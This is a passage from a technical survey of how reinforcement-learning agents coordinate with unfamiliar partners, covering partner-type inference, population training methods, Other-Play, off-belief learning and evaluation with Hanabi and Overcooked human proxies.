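The agent may see only the effects of a teammate's actions, or nothing at all. It can still update its beliefs if it knows how each type would change what it observes. Suppose the corridor is dark and the agent perceives its partner's side correctly only 80% of the time. It then sees "right" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if the partner is type A, and with probability 0.44 if it is type B. Seeing "right" three times raises A's probability to 0.83, compared with 0.92 in good light.

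Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues (2023), in *Making Friends in the Dark*, apply this idea to whole tasks. Their agent, ATPO, has a library of models, each of which combines a task with a way the teammates might behave. After taking action a and observing z, it updates the probability of each model m:

p_new(m) ∝ p_old(m) Σ_{x,y} O_m(z|y,a) P_m(y|x,a) b_m(x)

Here b_m(x) is the probability that the world was in state x if model m is right. P_m gives the probability of moving from x to state y, averaged over the teammates' possible actions, and O_m gives the probability of observing z in y. The agent keeps a separate belief about the world's state for each model.

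ATPO was tested on 70 problems from 11 domains. On average, the correct model was the most likely one after 5 steps, and its probability was about 70% after 10 steps and 90% after 20. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the performance of an agent that sees everything and knows the task and the teammate, ATPO scored at least 84% in every domain. When the library in one domain grew from 2 to 32 models, performance declined slightly but stayed above 70%.

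However, the library always contained the correct model, and in eight of the 11 domains the models differed only in the task, not in the teammate's behaviour. The figures therefore mostly show how quickly the agent recognised a goal. In Overcooked, where only the teammate varied, ATPO averaged 25.3 points, compared with 27.9 for an agent that followed a random model from the library at each step and 39.0 for one that knew the teammate's behaviour. Scores varied too much over the 32 trials for any of these differences to be reliable, but the averages do not suggest that inference helped.

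Learned models can also estimate what the agent can't see. Rahman and colleagues extended GPL to partial observability and compared several ways of making these estimates. Particle filters, which track many guesses about the hidden situation at once, best represented whether unseen teammates were present. Autoencoders, which learn a compressed description of the situation, represented the state and the teammates' actions more accurately, and agents using them earned more reward.

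In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) give the agent a separate memory for a partner who moves in and out of view. Networks use this memory to predict where the partner is and will be, what it will do next and what it tends to do in the longer run. They learn from recordings that include the right answers, but during play the agent relies on its own observations. With 12 unfamiliar partners in four layouts of a cooking game, the agent averaged 249, 78, 25 and 126 points, compared with 166, 62, 24 and 77 for the best other method in each layout. The difference in the third layout is well within the margin of error. The gains don't come from the memory alone, because the researchers also changed how they generated the training partners.

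## What can be done without any record of the future partners?

An agent can recognise a partner's type only if it has prepared for someone similar. Developers without recordings of the people or programs their agent will meet have to prepare it another way. Some train it with a large pool of artificial partners and hope that the pool covers the real ones. Others change the training so that the agent never forms arbitrary conventions that a stranger would need to know.

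### Best responses to a growing pool

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) generalises the pool approach in a method called policy-space response oracles. Each player starts with a single policy that acts at random. The program plays every combination of the policies found so far and records the average scores in a table. It uses the table to compute a mixture for each player, which assigns a probability to each of that player's policies. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a new policy for each player against opponents or partners drawn from the others' mixtures, adds the new policies to the pool and repeats the process. The other players' policies stay fixed while a new policy trains, so each training run is an ordinary single-agent problem.

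Depending on the mixture, this scheme becomes one of several older methods. If the newest policy gets all the weight, each player keeps responding to the other's latest policy. If all policies get equal weight, the scheme becomes fictitious play, in which players respond to the average of past play. The mixture can also be an equilibrium of the table, but Lanctot and colleagues warn that this prepares an agent only for situations that the equilibrium reaches, so they give every policy in the pool a minimum probability.

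They also measured how far agents overfit to the partners they trained with. They ran the same training several times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights and the chance events in training. Then they swapped partners between runs. If D is the average score of players who trained together and O the average score of players from different runs, the proportional loss is

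(D − O)/D

In laser tag, players move around a maze and score a point for hitting the other player twice with a beam, so their interests partly conflict. On the smallest map, agents that learned independently had a combined score of 30.44 with their training partners and 20.03 with other partners, a loss of 34%. On two larger maps, where players see less of the maze, the losses were 63% and 72%. A parallel version of the pool method with ten levels of responses cut the three losses to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15%. On the map with the largest loss, agents trained this way scored 18.72 with their training partners, only slightly less than the independent learners' 20.15, and 15.90 with other partners, compared with 5.71. In a game of collecting apples, where players hardly need to coordinate, independent learners lost only 0.3%.

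A growing pool may not contain every convention, though. In the matching game, the first partner tosses a coin, so A and B earn the same. Suppose both players settle on A by chance. The pool then contains a coin-tosser and a player who always chooses A, and the best response to any mixture that includes the A player is A again. Another run may fill its pool with B in the same way. While developing their Other-Play method, Hu and colleagues tried populations and level-by-level training in Hanabi, but none produced high cross-play scores. They later realised that such methods are bound to fail in their lever game too.

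### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse and colleagues build their pool from separate training runs, so its members can have incompatible conventions. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, produced the agent that outscored the clone-trained one in Overcooked. They train 32 self-play agents that differ only in the random seed, and save a copy of each before training, when it reaches half of its final reward, and at the end. The resulting 96 partners range from helpless to expert, and the early copies require no extra training. They then freeze all 96 and train a new agent, which plays each game with a randomly drawn partner. Since the partners never change, the new agent has to do all the adapting, and its memory lets it do so during a game.

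In the ten-round matching game, an agent trained with a pool divided equally between players of A and players of B learns to guess once and then copy its partner. An agent trained with a pool of only players of A learns to choose A whatever happens, which earns 10 points with a player of A and nothing with a player of B.

Leaving out the early copies lowered scores with other partners as well as with the human proxy. The average fell from 8.6 deliveries to 1.0 with untrained partners, which is unsurprising, but also from 11.2 to 6.9 with a group of mostly capable self-play agents. Strouse and colleagues also varied the size and memory of the partners' networks. This did not raise scores when the early copies were present, but it recovered part of the loss when they were missing.

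In the study with people, each of the 114 participants played a short tutorial and then 20 one-minute games, with agents and kitchens in random order. After every two games, participants said which of the two partners they preferred. The Fictitious Co-Play agent did significantly better than the clone-trained agent, a self-play agent, and an agent from a population that had trained together (p < 0.001 for each comparison). No other agent did better than it in any kitchen. The clone-trained agent and the population agent did not differ significantly in deliveries, but people clearly preferred the clone-trained one (p = 0.003), so the score does not measure everything people value in a partner.

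Recordings of the games offer some explanation. On a scale where 0 means using two pots equally and 1 means using only one, the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored 0.11 and people scored 0.14. The other agents strongly preferred one pot, as did the self-play agents of Carroll and colleagues. The Fictitious Co-Play agent also moved more than the others in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which suggests that people blocked its way less often.

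### When separate runs find the same strategy

A new random seed changes where learning starts but not which behaviour is rewarded, so if one convention is easier to discover or gives slightly more reward, most runs will end there. A convention that appears in only one run in a hundred has a 0.99³², or about 72%, chance of being missing from a pool of 32 runs. The pool can miss conventions even if all are equally likely. For example, four agents can divide four destinations among themselves in 24 ways, and 32 runs would miss about six of these on average.

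In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) studied lopsided pools of policies in a repeated matching game where some conventions were easier to find than others. They grouped the policies by how well they scored together. During training, the program drew a group first and then a member of it, so rare conventions came up as often as common ones. This raised the agent's score by up to 40% when test partners were spread evenly over the conventions, but the method can't add a convention that none of the runs has found.

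Other methods reward the pool itself for variety. Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP) gives a bonus for the randomness of the pool's average policy. Yan, Guo and colleagues, in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, write its objective as the average, over all policies π_i in the pool, of the expected value of

Σ_t [R(s_t, a_t, b_t) + λH(π̄(·|s_t))]

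where a_t and b_t are the actions of π_i and its copy, π̄ is the average of the pool's n policies, H is entropy and λ sets the size of the bonus. In the matching game, two policies that both choose A have an average with no entropy. If one chooses A and the other B, each still earns 1 with a copy of itself, but the average policy is now a coin toss with an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The bonus therefore favours a pool with both conventions.

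However, it also rewards differences that don't matter to a partner, such as whether a waiting cook steps left or right. A method called TrajeDi compares whole games instead of single actions and rewards policies for producing different sequences of events, but two sequences can differ and still call for the same response. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, describe a third method, LIPO, which avoids this by looking at scores. It trains policies that do well with themselves and badly with one another. For two policies A and B, such an objective has roughly the form

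J(A,A) + J(B,B) − μJ(A,B)

where J is the average score of a pair and μ sets how much incompatibility counts. The two cooks with different waiting habits gain nothing here, because they score well together.

An agent can exploit this objective by learning to recognise strangers and ruining the game on purpose, which lowers J(A,B) but makes it a partner that teaches little about cooperation. CoMeDi, a later method, guards against sabotage, but Liang and colleagues found that it can also exclude useful partners. In a kitchen that offers both onions and tomatoes, a cook who makes onion soup and one who makes tomato soup can spoil a pot beyond repair when they play together. CoMeDi avoided including both kinds in its pool, so its partners never used tomatoes, and the agent trained with them did badly with people.

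Large pools are also slow to train. Yan and colleagues report more than 15 hours per kitchen for MEP on a single graphics card, and less than one hour for self-play. They therefore use no pool at all. Their method, E3T, trains the agent with a partner that acts at random with probability ε and otherwise like the agent itself:

π_partner = ε π_random + (1 − ε) π_agent

The agent also learns to predict its partner's next action from the game so far. Yan and colleagues report scores comparable to or better than those of the pool methods. They also prove that a best response to this mixed partner, when paired with the original agent, scores at most 4αε/(1 − γ)² less than the original agent does when paired with itself, where α is the largest reward per step. With α = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 4,000 points, but no agent can earn more than 100, so the bound guarantees nothing in a long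 game.

Random moves make a partner less reliable without giving it a different convention. If the agent in the matching game always plays A, its noisy copy plays A with probability 1 − ε/2. The best response is still A, and the agent never meets a partner whose convention is B.

### Drawing new partners from a model

Liang and colleagues replaced the fixed list of partners with a generative model, a network that can produce new examples resembling its training data. Their method, GAMMA, records games between artificial partners and trains a variational autoencoder on them. One part of this network, the encoder, compresses a player's game into a set of numbers z that describes the player's style. The other part, the decoder, uses z and the history to predict the player's next action. Training maximises the expected value of

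Σ_t log p(a_t|z, history) − β KL(q(z|game) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term rewards accurate predictions of recorded actions. The second keeps the encoder's distribution q close to a standard bell curve, N(0, I), so that a random draw from it usually corresponds to a plausible player. For each training game, the program draws a new z and the decoder plays as the partner, while the agent learns a response by reinforcement learning. This gives an unlimited supply of partners, many with playing styles between those in the original pool.

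A partner in between two others isn't always useful. The decoder may turn the midpoint between a robot that keeps left and one that keeps right into a robot that wavers, which follows no convention. The model also can't produce a strategy unlike anything in its data. When Liang and colleagues trained it on CoMeDi's tomato-free games, the resulting agent never learned to use tomatoes, although it still did somewhat better than CoMeDi alone.

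Training on generated partners helped considerably when the original pool was better. Eighty people recruited online played one-minute games in Counter Circuit and in the new kitchen with two kinds of soup. In the new kitchen, teams averaged 64 points with an agent trained directly on the MEP pool and 88 with one trained on partners generated from that pool. Players described agents trained with GAMMA as more logical and consistent, and some noticed an agent adopting their habit of leaving onions on the counter.

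### Changing the surroundings instead of the pool

Self-play can also produce variety if the task keeps changing. Jha and colleagues use randomly generated kitchens for this, but their method, cross-environment training, requires a program that can generate new versions of the task.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, imitate such changes by altering only the reward. They pick a situation from earlier games and subtract a penalty whenever a partner enters it:

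R̃ = R − α if the next state is blocked, and R̃ = R otherwise

In practice, the penalty also applies near the blocked state and grows as the partner approaches it. In Coordination Ring, a partner that loses points in the upper passage learns to use the lower one and still delivers soup.

Two policies learn at the same time. The partner policy receives the blocked state as an input and learns by self-play to maximise its reward while avoiding that state. The agent's policy learns to maximise the ordinary reward, playing half the time with copies of itself and half the time with these partners, and doesn't receive the blocked state as an input. Blocking an essential state, such as the one in which a cook picks up a plate, would produce useless partners. The program therefore estimates the loss ΔV that each block causes and chooses blocks with probabilities proportional to exp(−βΔV). During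 training, β rises from 0 to 1. At β = 1, a block that reduces the reward by 1 point is about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen as one that reduces it by 3.

Kang and colleagues tested the method on four agents that start in the middle of a small grid and must reach four different destinations. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with their own partners and 77 with agents from other runs. Fictitious Co-Play raised the cross-play score to 236, and state blocking raised it to 957. The researchers also compared cross-play scores in Overcooked, again pairing agents from different runs of the same method:

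| Training | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| MEP | 83 | 143 | 205 | 43 |
| E3T | 38 | 98 | 165 | 105 |
| GAMMA | 74 | 142 | 182 | 129 |
| Cross-environment | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| State blocking | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

State blocking scored highest in all four kitchens after 30 million training steps, while cross-environment training had used 3 billion. Removing the blocked partners lowered its score in Counter Circuit from 168 to 38. E3T's weak results in Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring fit the objection that random moves don't teach an agent about other conventions.

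The size of the lead is less certain, because Kang and colleagues tuned their own method for each environment but followed the official implementations for the others. Baseline scores also vary a lot between laboratories. In Forced Coordination, self-play agents had a cross-play score of 138 in Gessler and colleagues' experiments but 10 in Kang and colleagues', so details of training can matter as much as the choice of method. The results with people are more persuasive. Forty participants played one-minute games, and state blocking had the highest score in all five kitchens (p < 0.001). People also collided least with the state-blocking agent and gave it the best ratings for smooth cooperation.

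### Partners who know more than one convention

An agent trained only with stubborn partners learns to follow. In a game where A earns 1 point per round and B earns 0.4, it copies a partner who opens with B, even if that partner would have switched to A. Over twenty rounds, copying earns about 8 points. If the agent instead insists on A for three rounds and the partner then switches, the team earns 17 points. If the partner doesn't switch, the agent goes back to B, having lost 1.2 points. Insisting earns more on average if the chance of a flexible partner is above 12%.

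ConventionPlay, the method of Sriraman and colleagues, trains an agent to make such attempts. It starts with self-play agents that each follow one convention and groups them by their cross-play scores. It then trains flexible partners, each a best response to agents from several groups but never all. The final agent trains with both stubborn and flexible partners. It has to find out which conventions its partner can follow and lead the partner to the best of them.

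Sriraman and colleagues tested the agent in a repeated matching game, a task in which partners try to meet at one of six landmarks, and a simulated assembly job. When every convention had a different value, the agent averaged 53, 66 and 54 on a 100-point scale with flexible partners, compared with 48, 54 and 14 for the best other method in each task. The gap was widest in the assembly job because two followers can wait for each other indefinitely. With a partner committed to the worst convention in the matching game, the agent tried alternatives for three to six rounds, while most other agents gave in after one to three. This lowered its score by about one point on the same scale. All the partners in these tests were programs, so it is unknown how people would react to a partner who keeps trying to change the plan.

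### Other-Play

The alternative to a wide pool is to avoid conventions that a stranger could not guess. Other-Play, the method of Hu and colleagues, does this with the symmetries of a game. A symmetry φ is a relabelling of situations, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. Self-play looks for a pair of policies π¹ and π² that score well together. Other-Play looks for a pair that scores well on average after a random relabelling of the second:

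maximise E_φ [J(π¹, φ(π²))]

In the lever game, if the agent always pulls the third of the nine equal levers, its relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine. No relabelling can move the lever worth 0.9, so Other-Play chooses it. In the one-round matching game, where A and B are interchangeable, every policy earns 0.5, which is the best strangers can do without meaningful labels.

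In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in 120 ways. Other-Play gives each player its own random relabelling during training. A pair can't agree that a yellow hint means "discard your first card", because the other player may see the hint as blue. The twelve self-play agents averaged only 2.52 points when paired with each other (cross-play), and Other-Play raised this to 15.32. When agents were also trained to predict whether a card is playable, the cross-play score rose from 17.65 without Other-Play to 22.07 with it.

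Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, then each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. In this small sample, teams averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting the points scored before a team lost its last life. Teams lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and in 85% with the self-play agent. The two agents played the same 20 decks with different people, and the Other-Play agent did better on 15 decks and worse on three (p = 0.004).

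The designer has to know the symmetries, and accounting for them doesn't remove every private code. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This rule works equally well after any relabelling of the colours, so training doesn't penalise it. A simpler case is a two-round matching game in which players choose A or B and see each other's first choice. If the first choices match, both players can repeat them or both can switch. Both rules treat A and B alike and work equally well, but an agent that repeats will fail to match one that switches. Treutlein and colleagues prove for a similar game with levers that Other-Play falls short of the best possible result unless all of its training runs produce compatible policies. They add a tie-breaking rule to choose among equally good policies.

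Ignoring labels can also be a mistake. Left and right are geometrically interchangeable in a corridor, but people in a given building may all keep right. Sriraman and colleagues argue that people often settle on conventions that reflect personal context and earlier encounters, even when one option's rewards make it stand out.

### Off-belief learning

Private codes of the fifth-card kind arise because each player learns what the other's moves reveal. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) prevents this by having an agent interpret past moves as if the players had followed a fixed policy π₀, while assuming that everyone will play well from now on. If π₀ acts at random, a move reveals only what the rules make visible. A player who receives a hint that a card is green then learns only the card's colour, not whether to play it.

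A game for two players, Alice and Bob, shows how agents trained by self-play can fail with unfamiliar partners. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the team 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and declining to guess earns 0.5. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and earn the team 1 point. Self-play agents learn to use the light as a code and earn 10. However, there are two opposite codes, and each is learned in half of the training runs, so a pair of strangers is as likely to lose 10 as to earn 10.

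With off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as if Alice had switched it at random. A guess would then earn 0 on average, so he declines and the team gets 0.5. If Alice removes the barrier, Bob sees the pet and guesses correctly, and the team earns 10 − 5 = 5 points. Alice therefore removes the barrier, and any two agents trained this way earn 5. If Alice instead learned an ordinary best response to a random partner, she would expect Bob to act at random even after he has seen the pet. Removing the barrier would then appear to earn about −4.8, so she would take the 1 point.

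In general, the new policy π₁ values an action a after the history h at

Q(a|h) = Σ_s B₀(s|h) [R(s,a) + V₁(s′)]

B₀(s|h) is the probability that the true situation is s if everyone has followed π₀ so far, and V₁(s′) is the expected reward from the next situation s′ if everyone follows π₁ from then on. The agent then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/T), so tied actions are equally likely and a low T favours the best ones. Since π₀ fixes the beliefs, one can calculate the values backwards from the last move. Hu and colleagues prove that this gives a single solution for any T above zero, so separate training runs should arrive at the same policy.

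They can then repeat the process with π₁ in place of π₀. An agent at this second level assumes that hints come from someone who shares useful facts, so it can infer more from them. In Hanabi, first-level agents averaged 20.92 points when paired with themselves and 20.85 when paired with agents from other training runs. Fourth-level agents averaged 24.10 and 23.76, compared with 24.14 and 21.77 for Other-Play with the same network. Agents at every level also scored higher than Other-Play when paired with a clone of human players.

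The guarantee of a single solution applies only when players take turns. In the matching game, both players move at once and there are no past moves to interpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play and may end at A or B. Hu and colleagues suggest having the players move in order but hiding the first player's move from the second. That makes the solution unique, but not necessarily good. In the lever game, the second player assumes that the first has pulled one of the ten levers at random. Pulling a lever worth 1 then has an expected payoff of 0.1, and pulling the unusual one only 0.09, so at a low T the second player picks one of the nine levers worth 1. The first player does best to do the same, and the pair earns about 0.11 on average, whereas Other-Play would earn 0.9.

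Hu and colleagues also note that people often create conventions during a game as they get used to each other, which their method doesn't capture.

### Do the partners in training resemble the partners in use?

Training maximises the average score over the pool, so the agent may play poorly even with a partner in it. If the agent falls 1 point short of the best response on average over 96 partners, it could be falling 96 points short with one of them. The average guarantees nothing about partners outside the pool. When the test partners come from the same method, high cross-play scores show only that agents trained that way coordinate well with each other. Other-Play and off-belief learning depend most directly on partners being trained the same way, because their guarantees assume that the partner has followed the same rule.

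Results from studies with people conflict on how well artificial partners substitute for human ones. Fictitious Co-Play did better than training with a human clone, but in Liang and colleagues' kitchen with two kinds of soup, the clone-trained agent outscored the agents trained directly on artificial pools. Liang and colleagues had 20 to 50 human games to learn from, while Strouse and colleagues had five per kitchen, which may explain part of the difference. The number of recipes may also matter. When there is only one, self-play agents of varying skill may cover most of what people do, but with two, people can want different soups, and a pool may lack one of these preferences.

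Liang and colleagues used their encoder to compare human games with those of artificial partners, and the artificial pools didn't seem to cover the full range of human play. They then adjusted the generative model with the human games and drew new partners from around the average human style. The agent trained with these partners scored 60% more with people than the best earlier method did in Counter Circuit, and 43% more in the kitchen with two soups.

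## How is success with strangers tested?

How well an agent seems to do with strangers depends on who the test partners are. Ideally, a test would give the agent's average score over everyone it will ever meet,

Σ_k w_k J(π,k)

where J(π,k) is the expected score of agent π with partner k, and w_k is the share of its games that it will play with that partner. Nobody knows these shares in advance, and most of the future partners aren't available for testing. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as agents from other training runs, programs written by other people, networks that imitate human players, or a small sample of real people. Each choice replaces the true shares with different ones, which can change which agent comes out on top.

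### Programs as test partners

The easiest test is cross-play, which pairs agents from different runs of the same training method and needs no human data. Agents that do badly with these partners are unlikely to do better with people. A high score is weaker evidence, because all the runs may share a convention that outsiders don't know.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, compared this test with one that uses unrelated partners. They had every pair in a pool of publicly available Hanabi programs play 125 games. With agents from other runs of the same method, fourth-level off-belief learning averaged 23.93 points and Other-Play 23.00. With the rest of the pool, off-belief learning averaged 13.54 and Other-Play 16.40, though the pool included several close relatives of the Other-Play agent, which may have helped it.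 SmartBot, a hand-coded program, averaged 23.29 with a copy of itself and 10.39 with the other programs.

A low cross-play score can also have causes other than conventions. Gessler and colleagues show this with a variant of the game in which Alice tells Bob whether a pet is a cat or a dog. Alice presses one of several buttons, each of which can light either of two numbered bulbs. Whichever button she presses, the pet determines whether the lit bulb has an odd or an even number, so Bob can always work out the answer without a convention. But self-play agents still fail with new partners. If Alice always pressed the third of ten buttons in training, Bob has seen only two of the twenty bulbs, and his response to the others is arbitrary. A Bob who trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

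Gessler and colleagues argue that much of the Overcooked research has the same problem, because varied starting positions removed most of the cross-play losses in the original kitchens. They conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination. This conclusion is strongest for tests between agents trained in the same way, because they often find similar strategies, whereas people may divide the work differently.

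Their replacement, OvercookedV2, limits how far each cook can see and shows the current recipe to only one of them. In one kitchen, this cook can pay a small penalty to press a button that reveals the recipe to the other. In another, there is no button, but both cooks learn whether a delivery was correct, so they can work out a code as they play. In a third, they have neither, and the uninformed cook has to infer the recipe from what the other puts in the pot. Each cell gives the average score with an agent's own training partner, then with agents from other runs:

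| Training | Button | Delivery feedback | Demonstration only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 172 / 36 |
| Self-play, varied starts | 156 / −17 | 161 / −55 | 170 / 112 |
| Other-Play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 149 / 47 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | 22 / 1 |

Varied starts hardly help in the first two kitchens, so those kitchens seem to test coordination. In the third, varied starts triple the cross-play score, which suggests unfamiliar situations still cause much of the difficulty there. Fictitious Co-Play used a fairly small pool of partners and might improve with a larger one. Gessler and colleagues expected off-belief learning to do well in the kitchen with the button, but they didn't include it in their comparison.

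### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Human proxies are meant to bring tests closer to real use without the cost of recruiting people for every experiment. Dizdarević and colleagues built a test of this kind for Hanabi, the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live and trained two proxies for the two-player game and two for the three-player game.

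Each proxy began as a clone of the recorded players. The clones often failed in positions that the recordings didn't cover. One three-player clone lost all its lives in 76% of games with copies of itself, which counts as a score of zero. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore continued the training with self-play, using the clone as an anchor. The proxy minimises

(1 − λ)L + λ KL(clone ‖ proxy)

where L is the usual reinforcement-learning loss and λ, between 0.1 and 0.3, sets how closely the proxy must follow the clone. After this training, each proxy scored zero in fewer than 0.4% of games with copies of itself.

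The anchor is essential for keeping self-play close to human play. In a separate experiment, a two-player clone predicted 67% of the moves in unseen human games. After self-play with λ = 0.2 it still predicted 63%, but without an anchor it predicted only 33% and coordinated poorly with the original clone. Dizdarević and colleagues also found that the proxies gave hints about as often as people did and knew about as much about the cards they played. In one game that the team analysed move by move, the proxies followed the human players' conventions in 88% of moves.

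Entrants receive 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games. The proxies run on the organisers' server, and entrants never receive them. Each entrant registers the experiment in advance and gets one run of 1,000 games for each number of players, which makes it hard to adjust an agent to the proxies by trial and error. An optional second test measures how well the agent predicts human moves in unseen games.

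The leaderboard opened in 2025 with the organisers' own baselines. These are the scores of the trained agents:

| Agent | Two players, mean | Two players, median | Prediction loss, two players | Three players, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 | – |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 | 11.55 |
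| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 | 12.87 |
| Clone improved by anchored self-play | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 | 6.34 |
| Clone alone | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 | 3.31 |
| *Best response to a clone of the full data* | 22.59 | 23 | 5.00 | 18.80 |
| *Proxies with copies of themselves* | 22.76 | 23 | 0.54 | 20.86 |

The last two rows are for reference, because their agents break the limit on human data. Scores lie between 0 and 25, so the standard error of an average over 1,000 games can't exceed 0.4. Off-belief learning's lead is very unlikely to be due to luck with the cards, while Fictitious Co-Play and Other-Play are effectively tied. But the standard error doesn't cover differences between training runs, and the organisers trained the Fictitious Co-Play agent only once.

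Comparing the median with the mean helps show how an agent fails. Other-Play has a median of 19 but a mean of 13.91. If its successful games averaged about 19 points, it scored zero in roughly a quarter of games. It usually cooperates quite well with the proxies, but sometimes the team loses all its lives because of a misunderstanding.

Predicting people and playing well with them are different skills. Among the agents that kept to the data limit, the clone had the lowest prediction loss and the lowest score. The best response to a clone had a loss of 10.82, meaning it gave the human move a probability of about 1 in 50,000 on (geometric) average. It still scored 19.41, because a hint or discard can be useful to a partner even if a person would have chosen a different move.

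### How much the human games are worth

The baselines trained on 1,000 games for each number of players and used the rest to check their progress. In the two-player game, a best response to a clone of those 1,000 games scored 9.25 points more than self-play. Cloning the full data, about a hundred times as much, added only another 3.18 points. With three players, the small sample added 5.55 points over self-play and the full data added another 6.91. A small sample can therefore be very useful even if the clone trained on it plays terribly, but how much a larger sample adds depends on the task.

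The best two-player agent within the rules was trained with off-belief learning and used no human data. It beat the best response trained on 1,000 games by 1.63 points and scored 1.55 points below the one trained on the full data. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that current methods make poor use of small human datasets. None of their baselines combined off-belief learning with the human games, so it is unclear whether combining them would do better than either alone. They had no off-belief agent for three players.

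The score of 22.59 points probably overstates how well an agent trained using a large dataset would do with real people. The agent trained against a clone built from the same games as the proxies, so it had practised with something close to its test partners. For instance, Hu and colleagues' best response to a clone scored about two points less with human experts than with the clone.

### When the test partner is also a clone

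Testing an agent with an imitation of a person can be misleading if the agent was also trained against such imitations. If the training and test clones share a weakness, the agent can learn to exploit it and get a high score that it wouldn't get with a person. For this reason, Liang and colleagues don't report proxy scores for agents trained against a human clone, and rely on games with real people instead.

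In the Hanabi challenge, the clone improved by anchored self-play was built by the same method as the proxies. It scored only 12.76 with two players, so sharing a method is no great advantage when data are scarce. Off-belief learning can't have gained from training data similar to the proxies', because it had none. The circularity could matter more if entrants get more data. The proxies' training set is secret, but *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) describes hanab.live games as public logs, so an entrant who ignored the data limit could build a close imitation of the proxies.

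The proxies also represent a particular kind of player, because all the recorded games follow the H-Group conventions, according to Dizdarević and colleagues. These are strategies that an online community publishes and teaches. Players combine them in different ways, so the proxies aren't all based on one fixed style. But the average two-player game in the full dataset scored 23.09 points, and none ended at zero. The beginners in Hu and colleagues' study scored far less, even with expert partners. A high score in the challenge is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would do with someone who has just learned the rules.

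All the checks on the proxies compare them with recordings or clones. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate validation requires games between people and the proxies, which they leave for future work.

Overcooked proxies are trained on much less data. Many researchers still use the recordings that Carroll and colleagues released in 2019. Zhang and colleagues split these games for their 2026 experiments, which left five per kitchen for the test proxy, and only three in Forced Coordination. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) reports that the players did nothing in 58% of the recorded steps, and suggests that the game ran too fast for them to react. A proxy trained on these games may imitate pauses caused by the game's speed as much as the players' strategies.

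Yu and colleagues concluded that tests with the 2019 clones can't fully compare methods, because the clones reproduce only part of the range of human play. In one role in Asymmetric Advantages, they also found that careful training made a much larger difference than the choice of method. The highest published score with the clones was 141, while their own versions of existing methods scored about twice that and their new method scored only slightly higher. A new method's lead over published scores is therefore weak evidence that its central idea works.

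Some evidence supports the use of proxies. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), which uses a clone as its test partner, cites an earlier finding that scores with the proxy correlated well with scores with real people. But a proxy that separates a strong agent from a weak one can still be unreliable when the agents are similar in strength. In Carroll and colleagues' study, the agent trained with a clone had a smaller lead with people than with the proxy.

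### Tests for rare situations

An average can also hide rare failures. Suppose an agent freezes in a situation that arises once in 1,000 games. A study with 60 people who each play five games has only a 26% chance of including that situation. If the agent then plays a million games, it will freeze about a thousand times.

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, adapted unit testing from software engineering, where programmers run a piece of code on a chosen input and check the result. They placed an Overcooked agent in situations where the right behaviour is obvious. Some tests concern the state of the kitchen. For example, a finished soup stands on a counter and the agent should deliver it, or the agent is holding something useless and should put it down. Other tests concern the partner, who may insist on walking through the spot where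 the agent is standing. The hardest tests require memory, such as when the partner has stopped moving altogether and the agent should notice and take over the partner's work.

Each situation has several versions, because a trained agent's behaviour can change with irrelevant details such as where an onion lies. A hand-designed planning program, run as a check on the tests, passed 86% of the kitchen tests, 95% of the partner tests and 75% of the memory tests. None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65% overall.

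Changes in training often improved agents' unit test results or their average score with 20 artificial partners, but not both. Agents that Knott and colleagues trained from starting positions taken from human games passed more unit tests, but their average score stayed the same or fell. An agent trained with a mixture of clones and planning programs had a much higher average score than one trained only with clones, but passed about as many unit tests. Knott and colleagues say the higher average was likely because the 20 test partners were half clones and half planning programs.

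Unit tests cover only what their designers think of. Knott and colleagues added cases after playing with the agents and looking for weaknesses, but they left out situations where several responses would be reasonable. Many coordination problems are like this, because the right action depends on the partner's preferences. A perfect result would therefore not show that an agent is robust, but a failure points to a specific fault that the developer can try to fix.

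### What people think of their partners

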